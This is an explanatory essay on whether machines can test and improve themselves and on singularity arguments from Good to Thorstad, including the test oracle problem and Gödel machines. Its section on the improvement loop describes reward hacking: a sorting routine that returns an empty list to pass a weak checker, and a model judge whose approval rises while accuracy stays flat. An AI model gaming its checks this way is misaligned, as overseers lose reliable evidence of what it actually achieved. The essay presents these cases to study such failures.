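# Whether machines can test, improve and upgrade themselves without human help, and how far off the singularity is

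## What it means for a machine to test, improve and upgrade itself

A self-improving machine is a computer system that changes part of itself, measures whether the change helped, and continues from the better version. Engineers have built limited systems of this kind since the 1950s. Much of the interest in them comes from a larger claim, which the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 and the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later developed. The claim is that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each design produces a better one. The result would be a technological singularity, a point after which machines more intelligent than humans drive progress too fast for people to predict. Whether this is plausible depends on how many of the separate tasks involved in improvement a machine can do alone.

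### The loop

Most systems that people describe as self-improving run some version of the same five steps. For example, a shop might use a program to sort its orders by date. The program's sorting routine takes each order in turn and moves it back past any with later dates, a method called insertion sort. This takes about 250,000 comparisons for 1,000 orders in random sequence. The program could also include a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, with permission to rewrite the routine.

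1. Propose a change. The model writes a replacement that cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. This method, merge sort, needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons for the same 1,000 orders.
2. Run it. A test program feeds a few hundred lists to the old routine and the new one, and records the outputs and the times.
3. Judge the result. A checker confirms that each output holds the same orders as the input, in the right sequence, and compares the times.
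4. Keep or discard. If the new routine is correct and faster, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the program deletes it.
5. Start again from the new version. Merging carries some overhead, so insertion sort is still quicker on very short lists. In the next round the model proposes a merge sort that switches to insertion sort for short pieces, and the cycle repeats.

The part that proposes changes is the improver. The score that determines which changes are kept, here a combination of correctness and running time, is the development signal. Sorting is an easy example because a few lines of code can check the answer. Most software has no such simple check, so something else has to determine whether the output is correct, such as a specification, a reference answer or a person. Testers call this a test oracle.

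Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaDev, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, found more efficient sorting algorithms that programmers now use in real code. These algorithms improved other software but left AlphaDev unchanged, so this was not yet a case of a machine improving itself.

Small differences in the steps can matter a good deal. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, built a toy program-repair system, with no neural network, in which one of 2,187 candidate programs was correct. A search that tried the candidates in order called the checker 1,094 times on average. In a second search, the checker also returned an input on which each rejected candidate had failed, and the search skipped every later candidate that would fail on the same input. It found the same program in about ten calls,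 and the saving came entirely from this extra information.

The value of revising the previous version, rather than starting over, is less clear. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had commercial coding agents write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, run them, read the record of what went wrong and revise. Revising the previous version produced a better program than writing a new one in all eight controlled comparisons. When the agents could instead write several new programs and keep the best, revising won only five of the eight. Some of the apparent learning in such a loop may therefore come simply from making several attempts.

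In the shop's program, the judging step could go wrong in two ways. If the test lists never change, a routine that stores the sorted answers to those lists will score perfectly but fail on new orders. Researchers guard against this with held-out tasks, which they keep out of the loop so that the system cannot be fitted to them. If the checker confirms that the output is in order but never compares it with the input, a routine that returns an empty list will pass every test, and faster than any routine that sorts. Returning the empty list is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what its designers meant it to measure.

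If the shop also wants code that its staff can read, a simple check won't be enough, and the loop may use a model judge, a language model or other learned scorer that grades outputs in place of a person. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the answers' accuracy, measured against hidden reference answers, stayed the same. They therefore separate the development signal from an audit, a test of the claimed improvement that played no part in choosing the changes. They argue that held-out tasks alone do not make an audit independent, because a grader that shares the model judge's errors will repeat them on new tasks.

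### What the loop can change

A sorting routine is ordinary code, so changing it means editing text. Current AI systems have more parts, and some are much harder to change.

The central component is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Before training, the weights are random. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. After trillions of comparisons, the network can continue text fluently. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

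Somebody has to supply that grader with correct answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay by ana15 on published training methods, reports that the developers of the Chinese model Qwen-3 paired each problem with a verified reference answer or a set of code tests. They used larger models to curate the answers and human annotators to check their accuracy.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Answering a question uses the weights but doesn't change them. If a user corrects the model, the correction becomes part of the text it processes during that conversation, but the weights stay the same unless the developer later trains on the exchange. Keeping them fixed is practical because one set of weights may serve millions of people, so a change made for one user would affect everyone. A model that changed its own weights would also need to be tested again for safety and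 quality.

The harness is the code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights, but less stable. An engineer can restore last week's prompt in seconds. A loop can also change the training data without changing the training method, for example by having a model write new examples. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) counted machine-written data and model judges among the standard building blocks of leading models, while AI that redesigns its own architecture and rewrites its own code was still at a very early stage in December 2025.

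The improver and the judge are both software, so a loop can in principle edit them too. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules in a form it could modify, and it generated and tested new ones. But it had no dependable judge. Ren and colleagues write that its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of those colleagues, had made the same criticism in 1987. Letting a loop edit its judge is also risky, because the easiest way to raise the score is often to lower the standard.

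Hardware is the slowest part to improve. A system can draft a chip design in software, but testing the chip requires a factory and months of waiting. Peter Bentley, professor of digital biology at University College London, sees hardware as part of the gap between current experiments and full self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, he says programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, but an AI that can conduct research, develop its own training and hardware, and test the results in real-world conditions is much harder to build. He was commenting on results such as those from A-Evolve-Training, a system that slightly raised a language model's benchmark scores over four rounds.

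A loop's editing permissions also limit which programs it can reach. Lu's largest test programs had seven operators each. The system could reach 81 different programs if it was allowed to change four operators, and 2,187 if it was allowed to change all seven. With only four operators open to change, even a better search could not reach the remaining programs.

### Three senses of self-improvement

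Self-improvement here means a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that raises its performance on later tasks. A chatbot that corrects its answer after a second look doesn't meet this definition, because the chatbot itself is unchanged and starts its next conversation where it started the last one. The shop's sorting program does meet it. So does the checkers program that Arthur Samuel published in 1959, which changed how it played based on its results, although Ren and colleagues note that its learning method stayed the same.

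In recursive self-improvement, the changes must also make the system better at producing further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. For example, the improvement would be recursive if a model rewrote the instructions it uses to choose what to try, and its later proposals were better as a result. A faster sorting routine would not qualify, because it does not improve the quality of the model's next idea.

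*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates two questions, "Does the system act better?" and "Does the new procedure teach better?" A rising score can show only that the system acts better. To answer the second question, Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what each produces. Without that control, a later improver may look better merely because it started with a better program to work on.

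Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, takes it to mean an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. Bai and colleagues apply it to their robot programs, even though the agent that wrote them kept the same weights, prompts and tools throughout. They say that the recursion applies to the program, not to the agent that wrote it. Under Yudkowsky's definition, their loop would count only as self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement also does not require one program to operate on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people and automated tests can form the loop together, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next.

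In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs, builds and tests its own successor without human help. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an "easy" route, where laboratories replace their human researchers with AI researchers, from a "hard" one, where a model reorganises its own network without wrecking it. The post suggests that the hard route may be impossible with neural networks. The easy route needs only AI systems that are good enough at the jobs researchers now do.

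### Degrees of "without human help"

Many arrangements fall between a person approving every edit and a machine working unsupervised. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes one in which a person decides what runs and when, while the high-volume work of generating data and testing candidate changes happens automatically. According to an article in Der Spiegel (2026), people in AI development still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and they still check what it writes.

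*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, sets out a more detailed scale. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori* counts 35 authors, and Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* dates the preprint to 10 September 2026, before any peer review. The levels below follow CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The right-hand column is an inference from what the higher levels add, since each level hands one more kind of decision to the machine.

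| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed | Choose the method, the data and the tests |
| 2 | Chooses how to upgrade itself | Decide what information and experience it learns from |
| 3 | Works out what new information or experience it needs | Revise the system when conditions change after release |
| 4 | Adapts to changes after release | Design the methods by which it improves |
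| 5 | Keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves | Provide computing power, set limits and oversee the process |

Even at the top level, people may still have a role. The preprint acknowledges a need for human oversight and substantial computing resources, UA.News reports. According to CNA, it requires improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, says software engineering is likely to advance more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and gives no timetable. Kayla Blomqvist, a University of Oxford researcher quoted by UA.News, doubts that the paper is a practical roadmap but thinks it may help in assessing the technical difficulties and safety risks.

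Each level on this scale describes who makes the decisions, not how well they turn out. Bai and colleagues place their robot system on the first three levels because the agent carried out the repairs, chose among strategies and gathered its own practice runs. The researchers kept control of the pass mark (95% success with no safety aborts) and the final test. The system produced passing programs for four of the seven tasks. It produced none for the other three in 18 campaigns, and most of the passing programs were first drafts that needed no repair.

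Whether machines can improve themselves without human help is at least three questions. Can a machine judge its own changes well enough that no human needs to check them? Can it make worthwhile changes to its weights, its code and the research that produces its successors? If it can do both, will its progress accelerate? This last question is separate because a machine could improve itself for years without human help and still gain less from each round than from the one before.

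## The argument that self-improving machines lead to a singularity

Good's case for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences. Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, a paper that many later writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs:

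1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled a gap in Good's argument by explaining why a machine that designs better than people do could design something better than itself. People would design the first such machine, so if it can improve on anything people can design, it can improve on itself. Its successor would be a better designer still, and could do the same. The step to an intelligence explosion is harder to defend, because Good gave no reason to expect gains of any particular size, or each new machine to arrive sooner than the last.

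Good devoted most of the paper to the brain, particularly how it might represent meaning and memory. He thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without first understanding more about human thought. Critics later used the same assumption to argue that the singularity was a long way off.

### Vinge's shorter steps

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, widened the argument to any intelligence greater than human and listed four ways one might appear. Engineers might build a superhuman computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the superhuman computer corresponds to Good's machine. Vinge suspected that using interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than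 building such a computer, because it starts with a working human mind.

He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, progress will speed up and will include the creation of still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the gap between people and animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. He argued that a machine that ran such trials much faster would open a similar gap between itself and people.

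This comparison is good evidence that faster thinking matters, but it applies only where thinking can replace trying things out. A factory still has to make a chip, however quickly a machine designed it. Vinge also distinguished the speed of thought from its quality. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at any speed, would arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had considered only weak superhumanity.

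Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world stop working. Science-fiction writers had already found that their careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not describe. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, considered the analogy that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. If the analogy holds, people could no more work out what a posthuman would do than an insect could understand human society.

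Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but he also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway improvement.

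### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, based his argument on a historical trend instead of a future machine. In his account, progress speeds up because each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds progress further. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and growth continues.

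His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines built during the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected that by 2019 engineers would be unable to shrink transistors any further, and that a new technology would replace transistors.

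From such trends he concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At the 2001 rate, the next 25 years would then bring a century of progress, and the whole twenty-first century about 20,000 years of it. His totals follow if progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached at its end, since the first 25 years then contain 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. Smooth doubling gives smaller but still very large totals of about 67 and 14,800 years. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed unit for overall progress. Computer speed per dollar can be measured, but converting it into "20,000 years of progress" depends on which inventions one counts.

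Kurzweil's singularity is also less literal than the name suggests. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes towards infinity. An exponential curve is finite at every date, however steep it becomes, and Kurzweil said so in 2001. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but seeing past the edge is difficult.

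In Kurzweil's account, people remain part of the process throughout. He imagined a thousand scientists whose brains had become mostly nonbiological, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today, using their abilities to become even more intelligent. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, treats the merger of technology with human intelligence as the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe, and he returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he dates the merger to 2045 and expects an AI that can do everything a person can do by 2029.

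The arguments of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil therefore depend on different assumptions. Good's explosion cannot start unless a machine can design a better machine. Vinge's singularity requires something more intelligent than people, most likely a machine but possibly an enhanced person, that can create its own successors. Kurzweil's argument requires only that technology keeps growing as it has. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that computers were already working out many details of the next generation's design, and said that the acceleration would continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". On his account, self-improving machines arrive late in an acceleration that is already under way.

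If machines could not test and upgrade themselves, Good's argument would fail and Vinge's would lose its main route to the singularity. Kurzweil's would survive, because people could keep upgrading machines themselves with better and better tools. A general slowdown in technology would directly damage Kurzweil's argument, but Good could reply that the decisive machine had not yet appeared.

### How fast the steps would have to shrink

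Chalmers traces the best-known calculation in this field to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996. It assumes that designing a computer twice as fast takes two years of work. An AI as capable as its human designers takes over the job and produces the faster computer after two years. Running on that computer, it can do the next two years' work in one year, the work after that in six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 4 years. The tenth generation would be finished less than two days before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more would fit into the time left.

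Chalmers adds that each machine might be 10% more intelligent than the last. At that rate, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. How long this takes depends almost entirely on how the time per generation changes. In each case below, the first generation takes two years.

| Time for each later generation | Time for 49 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
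| 10% shorter than the one before | 19.9 years | 20 years |
| 1 year, 8 months, 6 months (2 years divided by the generation's number) | 9 years | No limit |
| Always 2 years | 98 years | No limit |
| 10% longer than the one before | About 2,100 years | No limit |

If each generation takes 10% longer than the last, there is no date by which infinitely many have appeared, and even the hundredfold gain takes more than two thousand years. There may be no such date even if each generation takes less time than the last. If they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, the total time still grows without limit. Yet that sequence reaches the hundredfold gain sooner than steady 10% cuts do. Whether the process leads to a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive it would be. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would prevent anything from becoming infinite,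 but sees little reason to think human minds are close to the physical limits.

The size of the gains matters as much as the timing. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Infinitely many generations would add only about 21% in total, even if they all arrived in one afternoon.

Good's argument depends on the unstated premise that each gain in a machine's design ability is enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of finding the next improvement. The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself.

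Naam's figure seems too low on his own assumptions. The team, with an intelligence of 1, built a mind with an intelligence of 2, a task with a difficulty of 4. A designer twice as capable should manage a difficulty of 8, and so build a mind of about 2.8. Later generations would reach about 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and would never pass 4. Each machine would improve on the last, as Good expected, but there would be no explosion.

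### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to state the argument so that an opponent would have to say exactly which part is false. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
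2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

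Chalmers argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The move from AI to AI+ depends on how the first AI is created. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing more of it does not create geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately has a similar limit. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

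The move from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument but makes its hidden premise explicit. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent system is always a proportionately better designer of intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can always build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound and the 21% ceiling no longer applies. The thesis needs to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

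He defends it by suggesting that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet it made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. If an explosion doesn't happen, though, he thinks the most likely reason is that people, or the machines, choose not to continue.

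Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, which some researchers doubt exists. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming. If better programmers can write systems that program better still, programming ability will explode. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, will follow only if they improve along with programming, or if better programmers can build systems that have them. This version of the argument is closer to current attempts at self-improvement, most of which concern code. It also allows the process to begin in a system well below human level overall, if that system is good enough at improving itself, although Chalmers was unsure that any such system would exist.

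### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in an essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, science would have to speed up massively.

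They doubted that science would accelerate in this way because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that deeper study of a natural system usually demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neural structures, so understanding it gets harder as scientists learn more. According to *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity might occur some day, but after "a very long time".

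Kurzweil answered in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. He complained that the essay cited only his 2001 article and did not address the book's arguments. This complaint about scholarship is fair, but it does not show that the brake is weak. Kurzweil's more useful reply is in the 2001 article, where he argues that a slowdown in one line of research is normal and ends when a different method takes over.

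Something similar has since happened in AI. Developers produced today's language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of human thought. Chalmers had already listed machine learning as a separate route in 2010. Allen and Greaves were therefore probably wrong to make brain science so central. But their more general point, that each advance in a field can make the next one harder, applies equally to neural network research.

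### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad developed that general point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Part of his case is that the hypothesis requires very rapid growth. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most accounts of an explosion. Many of them instead assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, as in the four-year example. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the same kind of curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and United Nations projections had the total levelling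 off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary enough to need unusually strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself. He allows that it may matter little for progress a short way beyond current knowledge, but he is concerned with the many rounds of improvement that superintelligence would take.

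He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence is less decisive than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Chalmers had conceded that arguments on his own side face a similar problem, since an argument that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it.

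Thorstad is more persuasive on the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so he is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad makes a related criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 model assumes that improvement gets easier as machines become more capable. Bostrom cited the steady doubling of computer power as support, assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant. But the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

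Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* reports a counter-argument from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who hold that growth can feed on itself even with diminishing returns, as long as the returns to new ideas fall slowly enough. This would answer the claim that any decline in returns rules out an explosion, but Thorstad claims only that believers in the hypothesis have not yet given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last.

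His remaining reasons, physical limits and bottlenecks, bear most directly on whether machines can improve without people. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories take time and billions of dollars to build. Even one slow step can hold up everything else. Suppose a round of improvement takes ten days, nine for a machine to write and run its changes and one for a person to check them. If the machine's part shrinks to nothing, each round still takes a day. The loop then runs ten times faster, but the intervals stop shrinking and the four-year calculation no longer applies. To remove this limit, a machine would also have to do the checking, and do it well enough that its errors don't build up from round to round.

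## The objection that a machine cannot test itself well enough

The software tester James Bach (2007), in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, called the singularity an idea "conceived by people who aren't testers". A machine that rewrites itself has to find out whether the new version works, and Bach doubted that any machine could do this well enough. His blog post makes three separate arguments:

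- A program able to take over from people would need "an even more masterful program" to debug it. That program would need a better one still, and so on without end.
- Technology becomes more likely to break down as it becomes more complex. Bach predicted a "Complexity Barrier", and expected the resources needed to get past it to approach infinity.
- Nobody can write a test plan for an intelligence that nobody can specify.

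Bach illustrated the problem of specification with a Ferrari carved out of wax. People know how a Ferrari works, so they can easily tell the wax one from a real one. He thought nobody knows how intelligence works, so even smart people could mistake an imitation for the real thing. For example, a computer's win at chess is not evidence that it can help with taxes.

The regress argument has the most sweeping conclusion, because if it is right, no amount of effort would let a machine test itself. The other two arguments concern how many resources testing takes and what the tests should look for.

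### The exchange with Andrew

In November 2007 a commenter called Andrew, who worked as a tester and programmer at a large software company, challenged all three arguments. He answered the regress argument by saying that a program doesn't need to be able to debug itself. If it doesn't work well enough at first, developers can find and correct its faults, as they do with any other software. Bach asked what would do the debugging. He said that a couple of billion years of mutation and natural selection had debugged humans, and that the result is still buggy. This reply weakens Bach's own argument, since nothing more intelligent than a human debugged humans.

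Andrew pointed out that a smaller share of flights crash now than in the 1950s, although aircraft have become much more complicated. Bach agreed that complexity alone does not make a machine unreliable. He attributed the safety of flying to huge investment, some of it in simplifying the pilot's job, and to a preference for old designs whose problems engineers already know. A machine that keeps redesigning itself would have few old designs to rely on.

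If a machine has 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of working, and fails when any one of them fails, it works only 37% of the time. If every part has a backup, the machine has twice as many parts but works 99.9% of the time, because a part and its backup fail together only once in a million. So complexity can make a machine more reliable, as Andrew said. But backups cost money, as Bach said, and they help this much only if a part and its backup fail independently. Bach offered no figures for his claim that the cost would approach infinity, and told Andrew that he was generalising. His barrier differs from Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, which slows scientific understanding.

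Andrew mainly argued that technology need not be testable to work. He wrote that nothing is completely testable and no technology is free of bugs, yet progress has continued. Bach replied that he was asking for *sufficient* testing, and that asking for perfect testing would be silly. He compared the singularity to the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which the computer scientist David Parnas had argued would be untestable. Bach thought that people hoping to build an intelligence did not know what they needed to build, so they could not say what would count as enough testing.

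When people can recognise a failure, they can calculate how much testing is enough. If a system must fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, about 30,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that it meets the standard. For one failure in a million uses, it takes about three million trials. Testing is harder when a machine changes itself, because trials of an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one. Small risks also accumulate. If each change the machine keeps has a 1% chance of containing a harmful fault that the tests missed, there is a 63% chance of at least one such fault after 100 changes.

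Andrew also asked why the quality of the tests should affect whether the singularity happens. Bach answered that it wouldn't: "Testing doesn't make reality." He said tests only help people decide whether claims about the singularity deserve their attention. That is true of a machine that people build first and examine afterwards. But in a self-improvement loop, the test results determine which changes the machine keeps, so bad tests lead to a bad machine, and this makes Bach's objection stronger than he realised.

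### The test oracle problem

Software researchers had studied a version of Bach's problem for decades as they searched for reliable test oracles. The testing blog DevelopSense quotes the computer scientist William Howden, who wrote in 1981 that an oracle could be as simple as a table or a set of values worked out by hand.

A perfect oracle would accept all correct behaviour and nothing else, but nobody has one except in the most trivial cases, as Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Because real oracles can accept faulty behaviour or reject correct behaviour, *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats them as useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A self-improving machine that relies on one can therefore keep a bad change or discard a good one.

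Automation has helped much more with producing tests than with judging their results. A program can generate a million inputs overnight, but without an oracle nobody knows which outputs are wrong. Barr and colleagues call this a bottleneck for automated testing as a whole.

The problem is worst for programs that Weyuker (1982) called non-testable in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. These include programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", such as a simulation of next century's climate. Nobody would need to write such a program if they already had the answer. A machine meant to find designs that no person could find has a similar problem, unless a design is easier to check than to produce.

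Testers have several partial substitutes for the missing answer, and a self-improving machine could use any of them:

| Substitute | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another version | Separate teams write programs for the same job, and testers compare the outputs | Mistakes that the versions have in common |
| A known relation | Testers check that several outputs fit together as they should | Wrong programs that satisfy the same relation |
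| The previous version | Testers check that old features still behave as before | Faults that were already there, and faults in new features |
| Obvious failure | A monitor watches for crashes and similar errors | Wrong answers from a program that keeps running |

If a program computes the exponential function eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either result. But a program that computed 2ˣ by mistake would also pass, and so would one that returned 1 for every input.

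A self-improving machine can always fall back on comparing its new version with the previous one. This comparison is good at catching damage to abilities the machine already had, but it can't be used to evaluate new ones. When the two versions give different answers, the new answer may be the better one, and the comparison can't show whether it is.

Barr and colleagues write that when none of these methods is adequate, people remain the final source of information about what a program should do. But people make mistakes too. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that watches programs run and infers rules they seem to follow. Reviewers misclassified half of the incorrect rules it inferred from a set of Java programs. If every debugger needed a better debugger, human testers would need one too, yet they have helped produce a great deal of working software.

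### What mathematics rules out

Mathematics also limits what one program can determine about another. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly answer a question such as "Does this program sort every list correctly?" for every program. His theorem applies to any question about what a program does, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

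No program can check perfectly whether other programs sort correctly. Suppose one could. Take any other program, such as one that searches for a number with some rare property, and write a new program that runs the search first and then sorts its list correctly. The new program sorts every list if the search ends but never reaches the list if the search runs forever, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the search ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell whether a program will end in every case. For a related reason, as Barr and colleagues note, no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent.

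A machine could still improve itself in many ways despite this limit. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but a checker that is allowed to give no answer can still prove that some programs are correct. A machine that kept only the changes it could prove correct would lose some good changes, but it would not keep any bad ones. The theorem also limits people, unless they can judge programs in some way that no procedure could copy.

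Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that is cautious in this way. It works as follows:

1. People give it an initial program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its code, what people know about its surroundings, and a score that it should maximise.
2. One part of the program searches for a possible rewrite together with a proof.
3. The proof must establish that making the rewrite now leads to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone.
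4. When the search succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the search itself.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching, so the proof must also show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The machine builds its proofs from a few instructions that can only add an axiom or apply a valid rule to earlier steps, so it can't add an incorrect step. In theory, this answers the regress argument, because the machine doesn't need a cleverer program to check its work.

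The proofs are hard to find. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step proofs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them all. Schmidhuber's design instead tries short programs that generate proofs, which finds some long proofs much sooner. Even so, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Some true statements also can't be proved from its axioms at all, because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

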